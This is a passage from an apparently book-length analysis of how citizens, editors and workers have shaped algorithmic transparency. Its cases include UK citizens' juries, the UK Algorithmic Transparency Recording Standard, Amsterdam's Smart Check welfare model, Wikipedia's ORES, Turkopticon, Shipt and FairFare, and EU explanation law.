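The British ballot had three systems and no way to reject them all. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) are unusually frank about limiting discussion in their own jury. They asked Brussels residents to consider an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. Because their research project was about AI, they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI for this at all. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary".

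The choice of experts narrowed the discussion further. The jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, but not from members of local energy-sharing projects. They also had no data or working model to examine, so they could only produce general principles. One was that the system should provide access to its algorithms in plain language so that people can audit them. Pop Stefanija and Heyman observe that the principles closely resembled the abstract lists experts write without a jury.

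Attendance at the Brussels jury fell with each session. The organisers selected 20 people from about 100 volunteers, of whom 14 attended the first eight-hour session and nine the last. Participation held up better in the British juries, where all 36 jurors voted in all four scenarios. They also voted individually, so the split in Manchester over recruitment stayed visible. The Brussels jury worked towards consensus, which Pop Stefanija and Heyman think can waste useful disagreement.

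A benefits agency could reduce these problems by letting applicants help write the question before it books witnesses. Applicants might add "none of these" to the ballot, or ask for error rates for different groups. They might also discuss what a letter should contain and when it should arrive. The 2019 jurors did not consider the letter's content or timing, and the British government did not consult the public about the content of its own disclosures until 2021.

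## What changed when governments asked the public to shape their disclosures?

In spring 2021 the British government asked a group of citizens what public bodies should disclose about their algorithms. They designed a short notice for the people an algorithm affects, and a full public record for anyone who wants to know more. The government adopted the record and later made it compulsory for its own departments, but it has never required the notice. Amsterdam opened a public register of algorithms in 2020. The city's openness about a welfare model did not settle an argument over whether it should use one.

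### Five hours on parking, policing and recruitment

The British exercise grew out of a recommendation by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, that public bodies publish information about any algorithm behind a significant decision on individuals. The CDEI worked with the Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office, and the research firm BritainThinks to find out which disclosures would most improve public understanding (*Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector*, 2021).

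For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), BritainThinks recruited 36 people, of whom 32 finished. It chose them for variety rather than to represent the population, balancing people who trusted institutions against people who didn't. It also included 12 who had recently parked somewhere with a number-plate camera, done a video job interview or dealt with the police or courts. Between 9 April and 7 May, participants joined three 90-minute video discussions and did tasks on a website. They first reacted to one example, then compared different kinds of information, and finally designed prototypes with the moderators and commented on the results.

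| Example | What the algorithm does | Average trust, out of 10 | How participants wanted to hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Scores a video interview to help choose whom to invite | 3.9 | A notice in the job application, then an email on how the tool assessed them |
| Policing | Predicts from past crimes where and when officers will be needed | 4.7 | A leaflet and local radio |
| Parking | Reads number plates and alerts a warden to cars with no permit or payment | 7.5 | A sign at the entrance, with a code to scan or a number to call |

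As in the 2019 juries, participants' reactions depended heavily on the setting. They were relaxed about parking because the worst outcome was a ticket, and they thought parking had always worked that way. But many doubted that a computer could judge a job candidate.

Officials had set much of the agenda before the participants met. The participants chose among nine categories of information, which came from discussions with the two government bodies and a review of standards abroad. When they ranked the categories individually, "how does the algorithm work?" and "why is it used?" ranked almost equally at the top, and commercial information came last. After group discussion, contact details rose from sixth place into the top three, and most people moved risks, which had ranked third, out of the notice and into the fuller record. One woman, whose trust had fallen from 7 to 5, thought that "the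 risks will just cause upset and protest about algorithms". Participants also added a tenth category, the privacy of their personal data.

The category labels probably affected some of the ranking. Accuracy and failure rates came under "technicalities", which finished eighth. Yet participants had asked, unprompted, for evidence from trials that the algorithms worked, and many assumed that the public sector could only afford poor ones. A category called "how often is it wrong?" might have ranked much higher. The prompts for the "why" category were also slanted, since one was "why algorithmic decision-making is better than human decision making". Participants were asked to design only the disclosure, but they often found it hard to separate what an organisation should disclose from whether it should use the algorithm.

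### The two tiers

At first the participants wanted to know everything. Once they saw mock-ups, some became more selective about what they would realistically read, but most still thought all of it should be available somewhere. So they sorted the information into two tiers.

Tier one was an active notice that would reach the people affected before or when they encountered the algorithm. It would explain what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it, and how to ask a question or find out more. Tier two was the full record, which would be on a website, with a telephone line for people who are not online. The benefits applicant from the earlier sections would find the first tier in her letter but would have to look up the second.

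BritainThinks recommended both tiers for high-stakes uses but thought the record alone would probably be enough for low-stakes ones. The participants had asked for more. Even for parking, their lowest-stakes example, they felt strongly that drivers had a right to a sign at the entrance.

They also doubted that they would read the full record unless something went wrong for them personally. "I personally wouldn't," one said. Several came to think that journalists, researchers and charities should go through it on the public's behalf. But of the four participants profiled in the report, three rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 likely to look up more information if they knew that an algorithm was in use. People tend to overstate such intentions, and these three had just spent weeks on the subject. Their answers also assumed that someone would tell them about the algorithm. BritainThinks concluded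 that a published record was unlikely to have much effect on knowledge or trust by itself, because few people would know to look for it.

### How the notice became part of a web page

The Central Digital and Data Office published the first version of its standard that November. Now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, it consists of a template that public bodies fill in and publish on GOV.UK. The office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) credits the citizens with the idea of two tiers, which it describes as basic information for lay people and more detail for experts. It omits the participants' other distinction, between information that an organisation sends to people and information that it leaves for them to find.

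The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023, since updated) puts both of its tiers in the same online record, so its Tier 1 is the opening section of what the participants called tier two. Its guidance for officials is detailed enough to compare with the participants' tiers item by item.

| What participants wanted | What the Standard contains |
|---|---|
| A notice to the people affected, before or when they meet the algorithm | No such requirement; the guidance encourages bodies to publish or link to the record on their own websites |
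| What the algorithm does and why | A short description in Tier 1, with the expected benefits in Tier 2 |
| A way to ask questions, including offline | An email address and a web address in Tier 1, but no field for a telephone number |
| How to challenge a decision | A field on appeals and review, in Tier 2 |
| What happens to personal data | Fields on sensitive data, access, sharing and storage, in Tier 2 |
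| Human oversight | The accountable official's job title and an account of how people review the output, in Tier 2 |
| Risks and effects on people | A list of risks and precautions, with impact assessments, in Tier 2 |
| Commercial information | The supplier's name, its role and the type of procurement in Tier 2, but no field for the cost |
| Technical details, including accuracy | A field on model performance in Tier 2, for which each team picks its own measures |
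| One central place to look | A searchable collection on GOV.UK |

The government kept almost all the proposed content, along with the central website. The British participants had seen Helsinki's register during the exercise and wanted something similar because it had short summaries that readers could expand. They thought New York's long downloadable document was for academics. The proposals the government left out were mostly about reaching people.

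The benefits agency's model would fall under the Standard. The guidance gives a similar example, a machine learning tool that scores people to help a department decide whether they are eligible for benefits. The agency would therefore have to publish a record describing the tool, its data and its risks. But the applicant could receive her letter and go through the whole investigation without learning that a model was involved. If the letter mentioned the model and gave the address of the record, she would have most of what the participants designed. Agencies are free to add this information, and some public bodies may well have done something similar, but the guidance doesn't call for it. In its accounts of the rollout, the government measures progress by published records rather than by notices to applicants.

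None of the official accounts explains the omission. A likely reason is that a central office can write a template and run a website, but notices have to go into thousands of letters, forms and car parks that other organisations control. Officials may also have heard participants doubt that the public would read the information and reasonably decided to write for experts, even though the study had recommended notices because people would not go looking for it.

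The Standard also lets public bodies withhold details that would help people to cheat. Some participants had wanted this for policing, in case criminals learned where officers would be. For a fraud model, an agency might describe "information about the applicant's circumstances" without revealing that a recent change of address raises the score. Under the guidance, a vague entry like this is better than no record. An honest applicant with a wrong address on file would then have to find out about the error some other way.

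### Who revised the Standard afterwards

The participants had no say in the Standard once their sessions ended. They were consulted, in Arnstein's sense. Officials received their views, along with the results of separate workshops with civil servants and outside experts, and then wrote the template. Permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each department, later approved its scope.

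The next round of advice came largely from organisations that would have to comply. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Piloting the UK algorithmic transparency standard* (2022) lists the teams that tried out the template, officials from other public bodies, and nearly 100 representatives of private companies at two round tables for suppliers. Members of the public could answer an open call for comments. An open call is a much weaker form of participation than the 2021 sessions because it attracts people who already follow the subject, whereas hardly any of the 2021 participants had known that public bodies used algorithms.

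By 2024 the work had turned to making the template easier to complete. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), a post from the Centre, by then renamed the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, announced a better spreadsheet, clearer guidance and a new search page. It said the update aimed to improve the experience of public-sector users. Another version in May 2025 followed feedback from "users", again mainly the officials who write the records. These changes were useful, since a team is more likely to complete a template that takes three to five hours. But nobody appears to have shown the finished design to a group like the one of 2021 and asked whether it was what participants had meant.

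The 2024 post says that the Standard came out of "a co-design process with UK citizens". That is a fair description of the workshops, where participants helped to design prototypes, but a generous one of how the Standard was developed. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* is more accurate in describing collaboration with the public sector, industry and academics, "as well as a public engagement study".

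### From six records to 125

For its first two years the Standard was voluntary, and few public bodies used it. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. In November 2025 the minister Ian Murray (2025) still gave the total as "over 36" in the parliamentary answer *Public Sector*, which was true but many months out of date.

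The sources also give different dates for when the Standard became compulsory. The OECD article gives 2025, while the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) gives 6 February 2024. The government decided to bind departments on the earlier date, but it did not publish the rules on which organisations and tools were covered until 17 December 2024. It applied the Standard in stages, first to 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, then to other public bodies that serve the public directly. Many departments therefore published their first records in 2025, which probably explains the later date. The Standard remains voluntary for local councils and police forces, although some have published records.

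"Compulsory" also needs qualification. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, point out that no statute backs the Standard, departments face no penalty for ignoring it, and unregistered tools can still go into use. A central team checks each record for plain language and missing fields, but doesn't check the tool. The nearest thing to a sanction may be financial, since the government wrote compliance into its guidance on approving digital spending, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025).

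By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. This is progress from six records, but the departments drew up the lists themselves, and the lists would not include tools they overlooked or adopted after March.

The timing of publication limits what the public can do with a record. Departments must publish once a tool reaches its pilot stage, and may do so earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and its partners have argued for registration before deployment, so that people can comment while the design can still change. Under the present rule, applicants would probably learn of the benefits model after the agency had paid for it.

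### Did the records raise public trust?

Trust was one of the two things the 2021 exercise set out to improve, but there is still no published finding on whether the records have improved it. The Government Digital Service lists a March 2026 evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust on its roadmap for digital government. It writes that the work "provided insights" but doesn't give any. According to the entry, the team analysed published records. That could show whether the records are clear and complete, but to learn whether they affect trust, the team would have to ask people who had read them and people who hadn't.

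Other official documents from the period don't provide the missing information. The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers January to March, has a section on transparency but does not mention the evaluation. The department also didn't mention it that summer when it wrote to the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines public spending, about the committee's report on AI in government. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises the letter of 18 May, which dealt with old technology, funding, skills, procurement and digital leadership. In the letter of 14 July, Mian (2026), the department's top civil servant, wrote only about digital skills and how to measure them.

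Before the Standard existed, BritainThinks predicted that records without notices would do little for trust. Nothing published since contradicts this, so it remains the best available prediction.

### Do the experts read the records for everyone else?

As a fallback, the participants relied on specialists to study the records and raise the alarm. There is some evidence that this happens. Pi and colleagues cite a case in which civil society groups used the British records to investigate the government's use of algorithms.

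Results from the Netherlands, which opened a national register in December 2022, are less encouraging. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) summarises research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found in 2024 that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Regulators and campaign groups, the readers the British participants were counting on, said the information was of limited use. Nieuwenhuizen did find a benefit inside government, because filling in an entry made civil servants think about whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Teams in the British pilots likewise said that the template helped them ask useful questions. If this is the main effect of a register, it could still protect applicants, but citizens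 were told to expect a different benefit.

Governments have made different choices about whom such disclosures serve. In China, companies must register many public-facing algorithms before launch, and regulators can block a service that fails to comply. The register had 5,822 entries as of November 2025. According to Pi and colleagues, companies give the regulator detailed assessments of their own security, while the public gets short summaries in batches of Word documents. So the Chinese system has the enforcement that the British one lacks, but outsiders can learn much less from it.

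Under a policy that took effect in September 2024, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires most federal agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI. Each statement covers the whole agency in less detail than a British record, which covers a single tool. The statement is therefore quicker to write, and a reader can see at once whether an agency uses AI in dealing with the public. But an applicant who wanted to question a particular model would find little information about it.

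### Amsterdam's register and what it left out

Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish algorithm registers in September 2020, on a shared technical platform. The registers drew praise abroad, including from the British workshop. But according to Peljto and colleagues, the early critics Cath and Jansen objected that the registers mostly covered uncontentious municipal uses and left out sensitive ones, such as predictive policing and welfare fraud detection. A resident could find nothing there about the systems that might cut off her income. Cath and Jansen regarded these omissions as political decisions. The British participants liked the look of Helsinki's pages but had no way of knowing what had been left out.

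In *Tensions in Transparent Urban AI* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology examined whether residents wanted this kind of openness at all. They built a prototype of a transparent charge point for electric cars and discussed it with experts and citizens. Smart chargers vary how fast each car charges to avoid overloading the grid, so a driver may wonder why hers is slow. The experts hoped that transparency would make people accept the technology, but the citizens were mostly indifferent to the AI and found the extra information a burden. They also questioned its purpose, since they could not use it to change anything.

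This resembles the British participants' lack of interest in the full record, but it suggests a different remedy. A better notice would tell drivers that an algorithm sets their charging speed, but it would not give them a reason to care unless they could also ask for priority or object to the rule. Alfrink later helped write the test for meaningful transparency, which requires a disclosure to support action.

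*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a later study by the same team, examined what it would take to let residents object. The researchers made a film about an imaginary city vehicle that carries cameras and AI, and about ways for residents to dispute what it does, then showed it to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in a large European city. The civil servants worried about who would take part and whether those people would represent everyone else. They thought that any new procedure had to fit in with the city's existing democratic bodies, and that the city lacked the staff and skills to run it. The study drew on officials, so residents might have named other obstacles.

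### Smart Check

Amsterdam soon had a real dispute of this kind over Smart Check, a system much like the one in the benefits example. Smart Check scored welfare applications and flagged those that staff should investigate. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, reconstructs the system's history.

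The city's developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, gave it 15 inputs that excluded nationality and gender, and tested it for bias. They also presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body whose members include people on benefits, and were open about how it worked. The council still objected, because its members did not want the city to use an algorithm to decide which applicants deserved suspicion. They were not asking for a clearer account of the 15 inputs.

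That objection concerned the decision to build the model, so no explanation, however well designed, could have answered it. The council's power mattered more here than the city's openness. The council could only advise the city, which went ahead with a live trial in 2023.

An early version of the model had wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, so the developers adjusted the training data. In the trial on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. It also performed no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to help. The city dropped the project in November 2023 because the test results persuaded its politicians to stop, after the Participation Council's objection had failed to do so.

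## When have users and workers controlled the explanation themselves?

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check but could not stop it. Volunteers on the Spanish-language Wikipedia had more power over PatruBOT, a bot that undid any edit that a machine learning model scored as probably damaging. In 2018 they decided it was undoing too many good edits, and an administrator, also a volunteer, blocked it. They didn't need permission from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers and had built the model.

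People outside the organization that owns a system can influence it, and what it discloses, by supplying data, changing the model's settings, publishing what they find, or refusing to cooperate. Wikipedia's editors could do all four to some extent. Crowdworkers, delivery workers and drivers have had to rely mostly on collecting and publishing data.

### Models that editors could question

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes the service behind PatruBOT. At the time, English Wikipedia received about 142,000 edits a day. Each edit goes live immediately, and volunteers called patrollers look for damage afterwards. Machine learning can cut the number of edits they have to read by about 90 per cent. But before ORES, only three projects in 15 years had run such models for a whole language edition. The few engineers who could build these tools mostly wanted to remove vandalism quickly, and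 newcomers who made honest mistakes got impersonal warnings.

ORES divided the work that those engineers had done alone between the Foundation's team and volunteers. The team built and hosted the models, while volunteers could request a model, help define what it predicted, criticise its output and build their own tools using its scores. By 2020, ORES offered 110 models across 44 languages.

When a model needed new training data, volunteers labelled edits without seeing who had made them. Choosing the labels also changed what the models predicted. Patrollers explained that "damaging" covered both vandalism and clumsy edits by well-meaning people who needed a friendly reply, so the team built separate models for damage and good faith. On the Basque Wikipedia, a volunteer noticed that an article-quality model gave too much weight to category links and asked the team to remove them from the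 model. The model then did slightly worse on the formal tests, but editors said it matched their idea of quality better. Participants in the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed rarely had such influence over a model.

On the Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer editor called Rotpunkt set up a public page where patrollers could list good edits that ORES had wrongly flagged. Within hours they had begun sorting the mistakes by theme, one of which was the verb "ha" ("has"). The ORES team had put "ha" on a list of informal words because vandals writing in English often type it as laughter. The team removed "ha" from the Italian list but kept "hahaha".

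To find out why ORES had scored an edit as it did, anyone could change one of the model's inputs and request a new score. In one example, ORES put the chance of damage at 6.1 per cent if the editor was registered and 8.8 per cent if not. This is a counterfactual explanation, and people could get one for any edit without going through the Foundation's staff. After complaints that ORES was biased against unregistered editors, the team ran the same test on a large set of edits. The older type of model flagged nearly all of them when the editors were entered as anonymous or new, while a newer type still distinguished good edits from bad.

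Sage Ross used the same feature to help students who write for Wikipedia as coursework. His tool uses ORES to rate a draft as if it had one more image, citation or heading, then suggests whichever change would raise the rating most. Halfaker and Geiger had not thought of this use, and Ross did not need to ask them before building the tool.

### Choosing a threshold

ORES gives each edit a likelihood of damage between 0 and 1, and whoever uses the score sets the threshold. Volunteers could query ORES for the threshold that met a goal they chose, such as reading as few edits as possible while still catching 75 per cent of the damaging ones. For English Wikipedia, that threshold was 0.32. At that setting, ORES also flagged 8.7 per cent of good edits, and only 23 per cent of the edits it flagged were damaging.

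Together, these rates imply that about 340 of every 10,000 edits are damaging. The table compares this setting with the model's default yes-or-no prediction, which caught 55.5 per cent of damaging edits and flagged 3.8 per cent of good ones.

| Out of 10,000 edits | Threshold of 0.32 | Default prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits caught | 255 of 340 | 189 of 340 |
| Damaging edits missed | 85 | 151 |
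| Good edits wrongly flagged | 840 of 9,660 | 367 of 9,660 |
| Edits to check in total | 1,095 | 556 |

The better threshold depends on what happens to a flagged edit. If a patroller reads each one, the 840 false alarms take some time but do little harm, and the lower threshold catches 66 more damaging edits. A bot with the same threshold would undo 840 good edits to remove 255 bad ones. For such bots, Halfaker and Geiger suggest a threshold at which at least 90 per cent of flags are right, even though this lets more damage through.

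PatruBOT's developer had set its threshold too low. Editors asked the ORES team why ORES had rated their edits poorly, and the team didn't understand why they were asking until someone mentioned the bot. Spanish editors then listed the bot's mistakes on a wiki page and agreed that it should stop until somebody fixed it. They judged it by examples, without using technical terms such as error rates. Another bot, SeroBOT, took over later in 2018 with a higher threshold.

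Dutch editors used their power to refuse before any model existed. When two of them proposed a model of article quality, others objected that an algorithm could not measure what they cared about and that a model made for English would not suit them. The editors agreed to a trial after learning that the model would use their own quality scale and that only those who opted in would see its scores.

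The Foundation's team still had to approve every model and could change or remove any of them. Halfaker led that team, so this is largely the builders' own account, although many of the discussions are public. The editors who gained control were those who took part, and they were mostly experienced. A newcomer whose edit a bot has undone is a decision subject, but she probably doesn't know that there is a page for discussing the bot.

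### After ORES

The Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a system for hosting models, and documents the models in model cards. These are short pages that describe a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. They are on a public wiki, so editors can discuss and correct them like any other wiki page.

In June 2025 the Foundation announced a trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles, for mobile readers who had opted in. Each summary would be labelled as unverified. Many editors objected on a public discussion page, often because errors could damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability, and the Foundation paused the trial. As with Smart Check, disclosure could not satisfy people who objected to the system itself. Editors had no formal veto over the trial, but they had considerable leverage because Wikipedia depends on their unpaid work.

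### Crowdworkers review the people who hire them

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs such as labelling images, had much less leverage. Employers there can reject finished work and keep it without paying. Each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, which employers use to decide who may take their jobs. Some employers judge work automatically, for example by discarding any answer that differs from the majority's. Workers can ask for a reason, but Amazon doesn't make employers reply. One large employer explained that reading a worker's email cost more than the job had paid.

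In *Turkopticon*, Irani and Silberman asked 67 of these workers what a workers' bill of rights should contain. Thirty-five felt that employers regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. In response, the researchers built a browser extension, also called Turkopticon, that shows workers' reviews next to each employer's name. Reviewers rate how well an employer communicates and pays, and how fairly and promptly it approves work. They must also add a comment. The extension partly hides their email addresses to protect them from retaliation.

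In Murray-Rust and colleagues' terms, this gave workers transparency upwards, about the people who hired them, and sideways, among themselves. Workers can learn from a review that an employer rejects good work, but not why the employer rejected a particular job. The ratings were also crude, since two dollars an hour might seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States.

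At its peak, 20,000 workers used Turkopticon each month. Its makers had hoped to embarrass Amazon into building its own ratings of employers. In a question-and-answer text hosted by the German trade union IG Metall, they report that Amazon's executives instead said that "the community handles the problems". The tool made Mechanical Turk more bearable, which reduced the pressure on Amazon to fix it.

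Workers later took over the project. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025) describes how 40 of them discussed the project's future in workshops that began after Irani won a grant in 2019. A committee of workers and allies emerged, and only the workers could vote on its key decisions. In a 2020 survey, workers overwhelmingly wanted to stop mass rejections, in which an employer refuses a whole batch of finished work. The organisers petitioned Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker's rating, suggesting ten a day, and gathered a few thousand signatures.

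Amazon met the organisers several times over three years but made no concrete change. In 2022 a company called AI Insights rejected the work done on all 70,000 of its tasks. Six months later Amazon admitted that the rejections were wrong but refused to compensate the workers. The organisers have had more success with individual cases, such as helping workers recover accounts that Amazon had suspended by mistake.

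### Delivery workers test a new pay formula

Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5 per cent of the order's value. In 2020 it began switching them to an algorithm that also used factors such as mileage and shopping time. Shipt called the new system fairer but did not publish the formula, so workers could not check the claim.

Some workers sent screenshots of their pay records to organisers, who typed the figures into a spreadsheet. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the Shipt Calculator, a tool that replaced this manual entry. Workers texted their screenshots to a chatbot, which extracted the figures and replied with a summary of their pay. The organisers chose text messages over a website, agreed the research questions with the researchers and edited the chatbot's script. Workers and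 organisers therefore had real influence over the investigation, but only the researchers had access to the full data.

The method relied on the old formula. For each order, the researchers calculated what Shipt would have paid before the change and compared it with the actual payment. One order in their sample data was worth $187.55, and Shipt paid the worker $14.00 for it. The old formula would have given:

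$5.00 + (0.075 × $187.55) = $19.07

The worker earned $5.07 less under the new system. The final dataset had 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Average pay per order had risen, which fitted Shipt's account, but 41 per cent of the workers were earning less. Half of those had lost at least 10 per cent, and the same people tended to lose week after week. If Shipt had published only the average, the figure would have been accurate but would have hidden these losses.

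Coworker.org, the non-profit that supported the campaign, published the 41 per cent figure in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, which used a slightly larger dataset of 213 workers. In October 2020 some Shipt workers went on strike and demanded transparency about pay. Calacci and Pentland do not report that Shipt disclosed the formula or restored anyone's pay.

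The 140 workers were volunteers recruited by organisers from a workforce of about 200,000. People who suspected a pay cut had more reason to join, so the proportion of workers who lost pay may have been lower across the company. The comparison is still solid for those who took part, because it compares the pay for each order with what the old formula would have paid for the same order. It could not show why some workers lost and others gained. The researchers found no pattern by state and had no other information about the workers to test.

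### Drivers measure the platform's share

Ride-hail drivers in Colorado wanted figures for a political campaign after their union failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some organisers thought the bill failed because company lobbyists could cite internal data while the union had only anecdotes. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe building a tool with the union to collect drivers' records before the next attempt. An organiser suggested measuring the take rate, which is the share of the fare, excluding tips, that the platform keeps.

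The researchers first proposed that drivers display a code that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. They dropped the idea after drivers pointed out that a passenger might complain and the platform might then close the driver's account. With FairFare, drivers instead link their Uber accounts through Argyle, a commercial service that can retrieve both the passenger's price and the driver's pay.

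The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 trips from 2017 onwards. Uber's average take rate was 30 per cent. It peaked at about 44 per cent around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24 per cent in 2024. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers left out trips on which the platform's fee was negative, which can happen when a passenger gets a discount. Drivers who answered a survey estimated the current rate at 55 per cent on average, but their actual rate was 33 per cent. They thought 21 per cent would be fair.

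The union's second attempt succeeded, and the governor signed the bill in June 2024. Ride-hail companies must now show on a single screen, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Enforcement began in February 2025, according to *FareShare* (2025), which describes a related tool for estimating the wages drivers lose when a platform shuts them out. Drivers can now work out the platform's take rate themselves, but the law sets no limit on it. Platforms still withhold most of the data on how they assign rides and decide who qualifies for promotions.

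It is hard to tell how much FairFare contributed. Two organisers said it had helped them decide what to demand and prepare to negotiate. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any wording in the law to their data, and they admit that organisers may have been reluctant to criticise researchers they hoped to keep working with. One of the researchers was also a part-time organiser for the union.

The organisers found striking cases, such as trips on which Uber kept at least 80 per cent of the fare, more useful than averages. When the figures did not support their members' stories, they looked for ways to produce data that did. That is understandable in a negotiation, but it means people who control their own investigation can be as selective as a company. Publishing the full results, including the gap between drivers' guesses and the actual rate, was a useful safeguard.

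### Why the editors had more control

| Case | What people could use | What they achieved | What they could not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | Labels, thresholds, public lists of errors, refusal | Corrected models and stopped a bot | The final say over which models ran |
| Turkopticon | Reviews, a petition, avoiding bad employers | Warnings about employers | A change in Amazon's rules on rejection |
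| Shipt Calculator | Pooled pay records, publicity, a strike | Proof that many of them had lost pay | The new formula |
| FairFare | Pooled trip records, lobbying | Evidence for a disclosure law | An account of how Uber sets fares and pay |

Wikipedia's editors could change the system they were investigating. The workers could reveal what a platform was doing, but they could not make it explain why. In Colorado, the legislature had to force even a partial disclosure.

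One reason is that the editors were already organised. They had discussion pages, administrators and long-standing procedures for regulating bots, so they could turn complaints about PatruBOT into a decision. Crowdworkers were spread across several countries and met on separate forums, where arguments about workers' rights could end in what they called "mega-drama". Elmqvist and colleagues likewise link the early Scandinavian projects to strong unions and worker protections.

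These projects also depended on access to data. Wikipedia's edits are public, and so were the training data and code behind ORES. Shipt workers had only their own pay records, and drivers depended on Argyle. The researchers who built FairFare had to leave out Lyft, Uber's main rival, because Argyle's Lyft data did not include passengers' prices at the time. Uber could also try to restrict access. Platform workers in Europe have some legal rights to their data, which the next section covers.

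The threat to refuse has to be credible. The Foundation would be in serious trouble if enough editors left, but Amazon had a surplus of workers and could do without the dissatisfied ones. A worker who avoided a bad employer therefore protected herself but put little pressure on Amazon.

Benefits applicants' position is closer to the crowdworkers'. They could pool their letters, as Shipt's workers pooled their pay records, and might discover that the agency keeps flagging people who have recently moved. But they would have no old formula to compare the model with, and they would need records from applicants the agency did not flag. They also can't strike. An applicants' group would probably need allies with more leverage, such as the caseworkers' union, or a place on a joint board with the power to stop the model.

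### The cost to volunteers

Some ORES models needed tens of thousands of labelled examples, a heavy burden for a small language community. Shipt's organisers spent many hours copying out pay records before they had the chatbot. Drivers who joined FairFare risked their privacy, since records of where and when someone works can identify them, and a platform might obtain the data through a court order.

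Workers also still depended on people with technical skills. When Calacci and Pentland published their paper, no worker group had adopted the Shipt Calculator without researchers. Irani tried to train two crowdworkers to maintain Turkopticon's software but found that the skills would take years to learn. Sympathetic software engineers now maintain it under the workers' direction.

Burnout was common among Turkopticon's volunteers during its first decade, and Irani grew tired of doing repair work that she thought Amazon should have done. The workers who took over explained that for gig workers, "time organizing is time off the job", and asked better-paid people in the technology industry for regular donations.

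## When does the law give people a say in how AI is explained to them?

Shipt's delivery workers had to collect screenshots to find out how a new algorithm had changed their pay. In the European Union, people in a similar position often have a legal right to an explanation. Far fewer have a right to a say in what the explanation contains or in the system behind it, and nearly all of those who do are employees. People who only have a right to an explanation can complain if it falls below the legal minimum, but the organisation otherwise decides what it contains.

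| Law | What people can demand to know | What they can help decide | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | How a fully automated decision about them came about | Very little: organisations must seek people's views on risky uses of data only "where appropriate" | The organisation, within limits set by regulators and courts |
| AI Act, the EU's main law on AI | What part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them | Nothing | The organisation, within the same kind of limits |
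| EU Platform Work Directive | How apps such as Uber monitor workers and make decisions about them | Employees' representatives can comment before major changes | The platform |
| German Works Constitution Act | What monitoring technology and AI the employer plans to use | Whether and how the employer introduces monitoring technology | A conciliation committee, if the two sides can't agree |

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

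An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The company went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect, and lost in October 2019.

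According to the judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, the company then told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, ruled that she had already received enough information. She had received a score that suggested very good credit and a statement that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting". This explanation apparently concerned a different result from the profile behind the refusal, which had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

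CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to tell her. In February 2025 the Court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the company must give one even if its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

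The benefits agency might meet this standard by adding one sentence to the applicants' draft letter: "If our register did not show a recent move, the model would not have flagged you." The words "actually applied" also limit what a workshop can choose. For example, the agency could not use the applicants' kindly sentence about unreported rent as the reason for a flag. If the agency retrains its model every January, it needs to store enough about the old version to explain last year's decisions truthfully.

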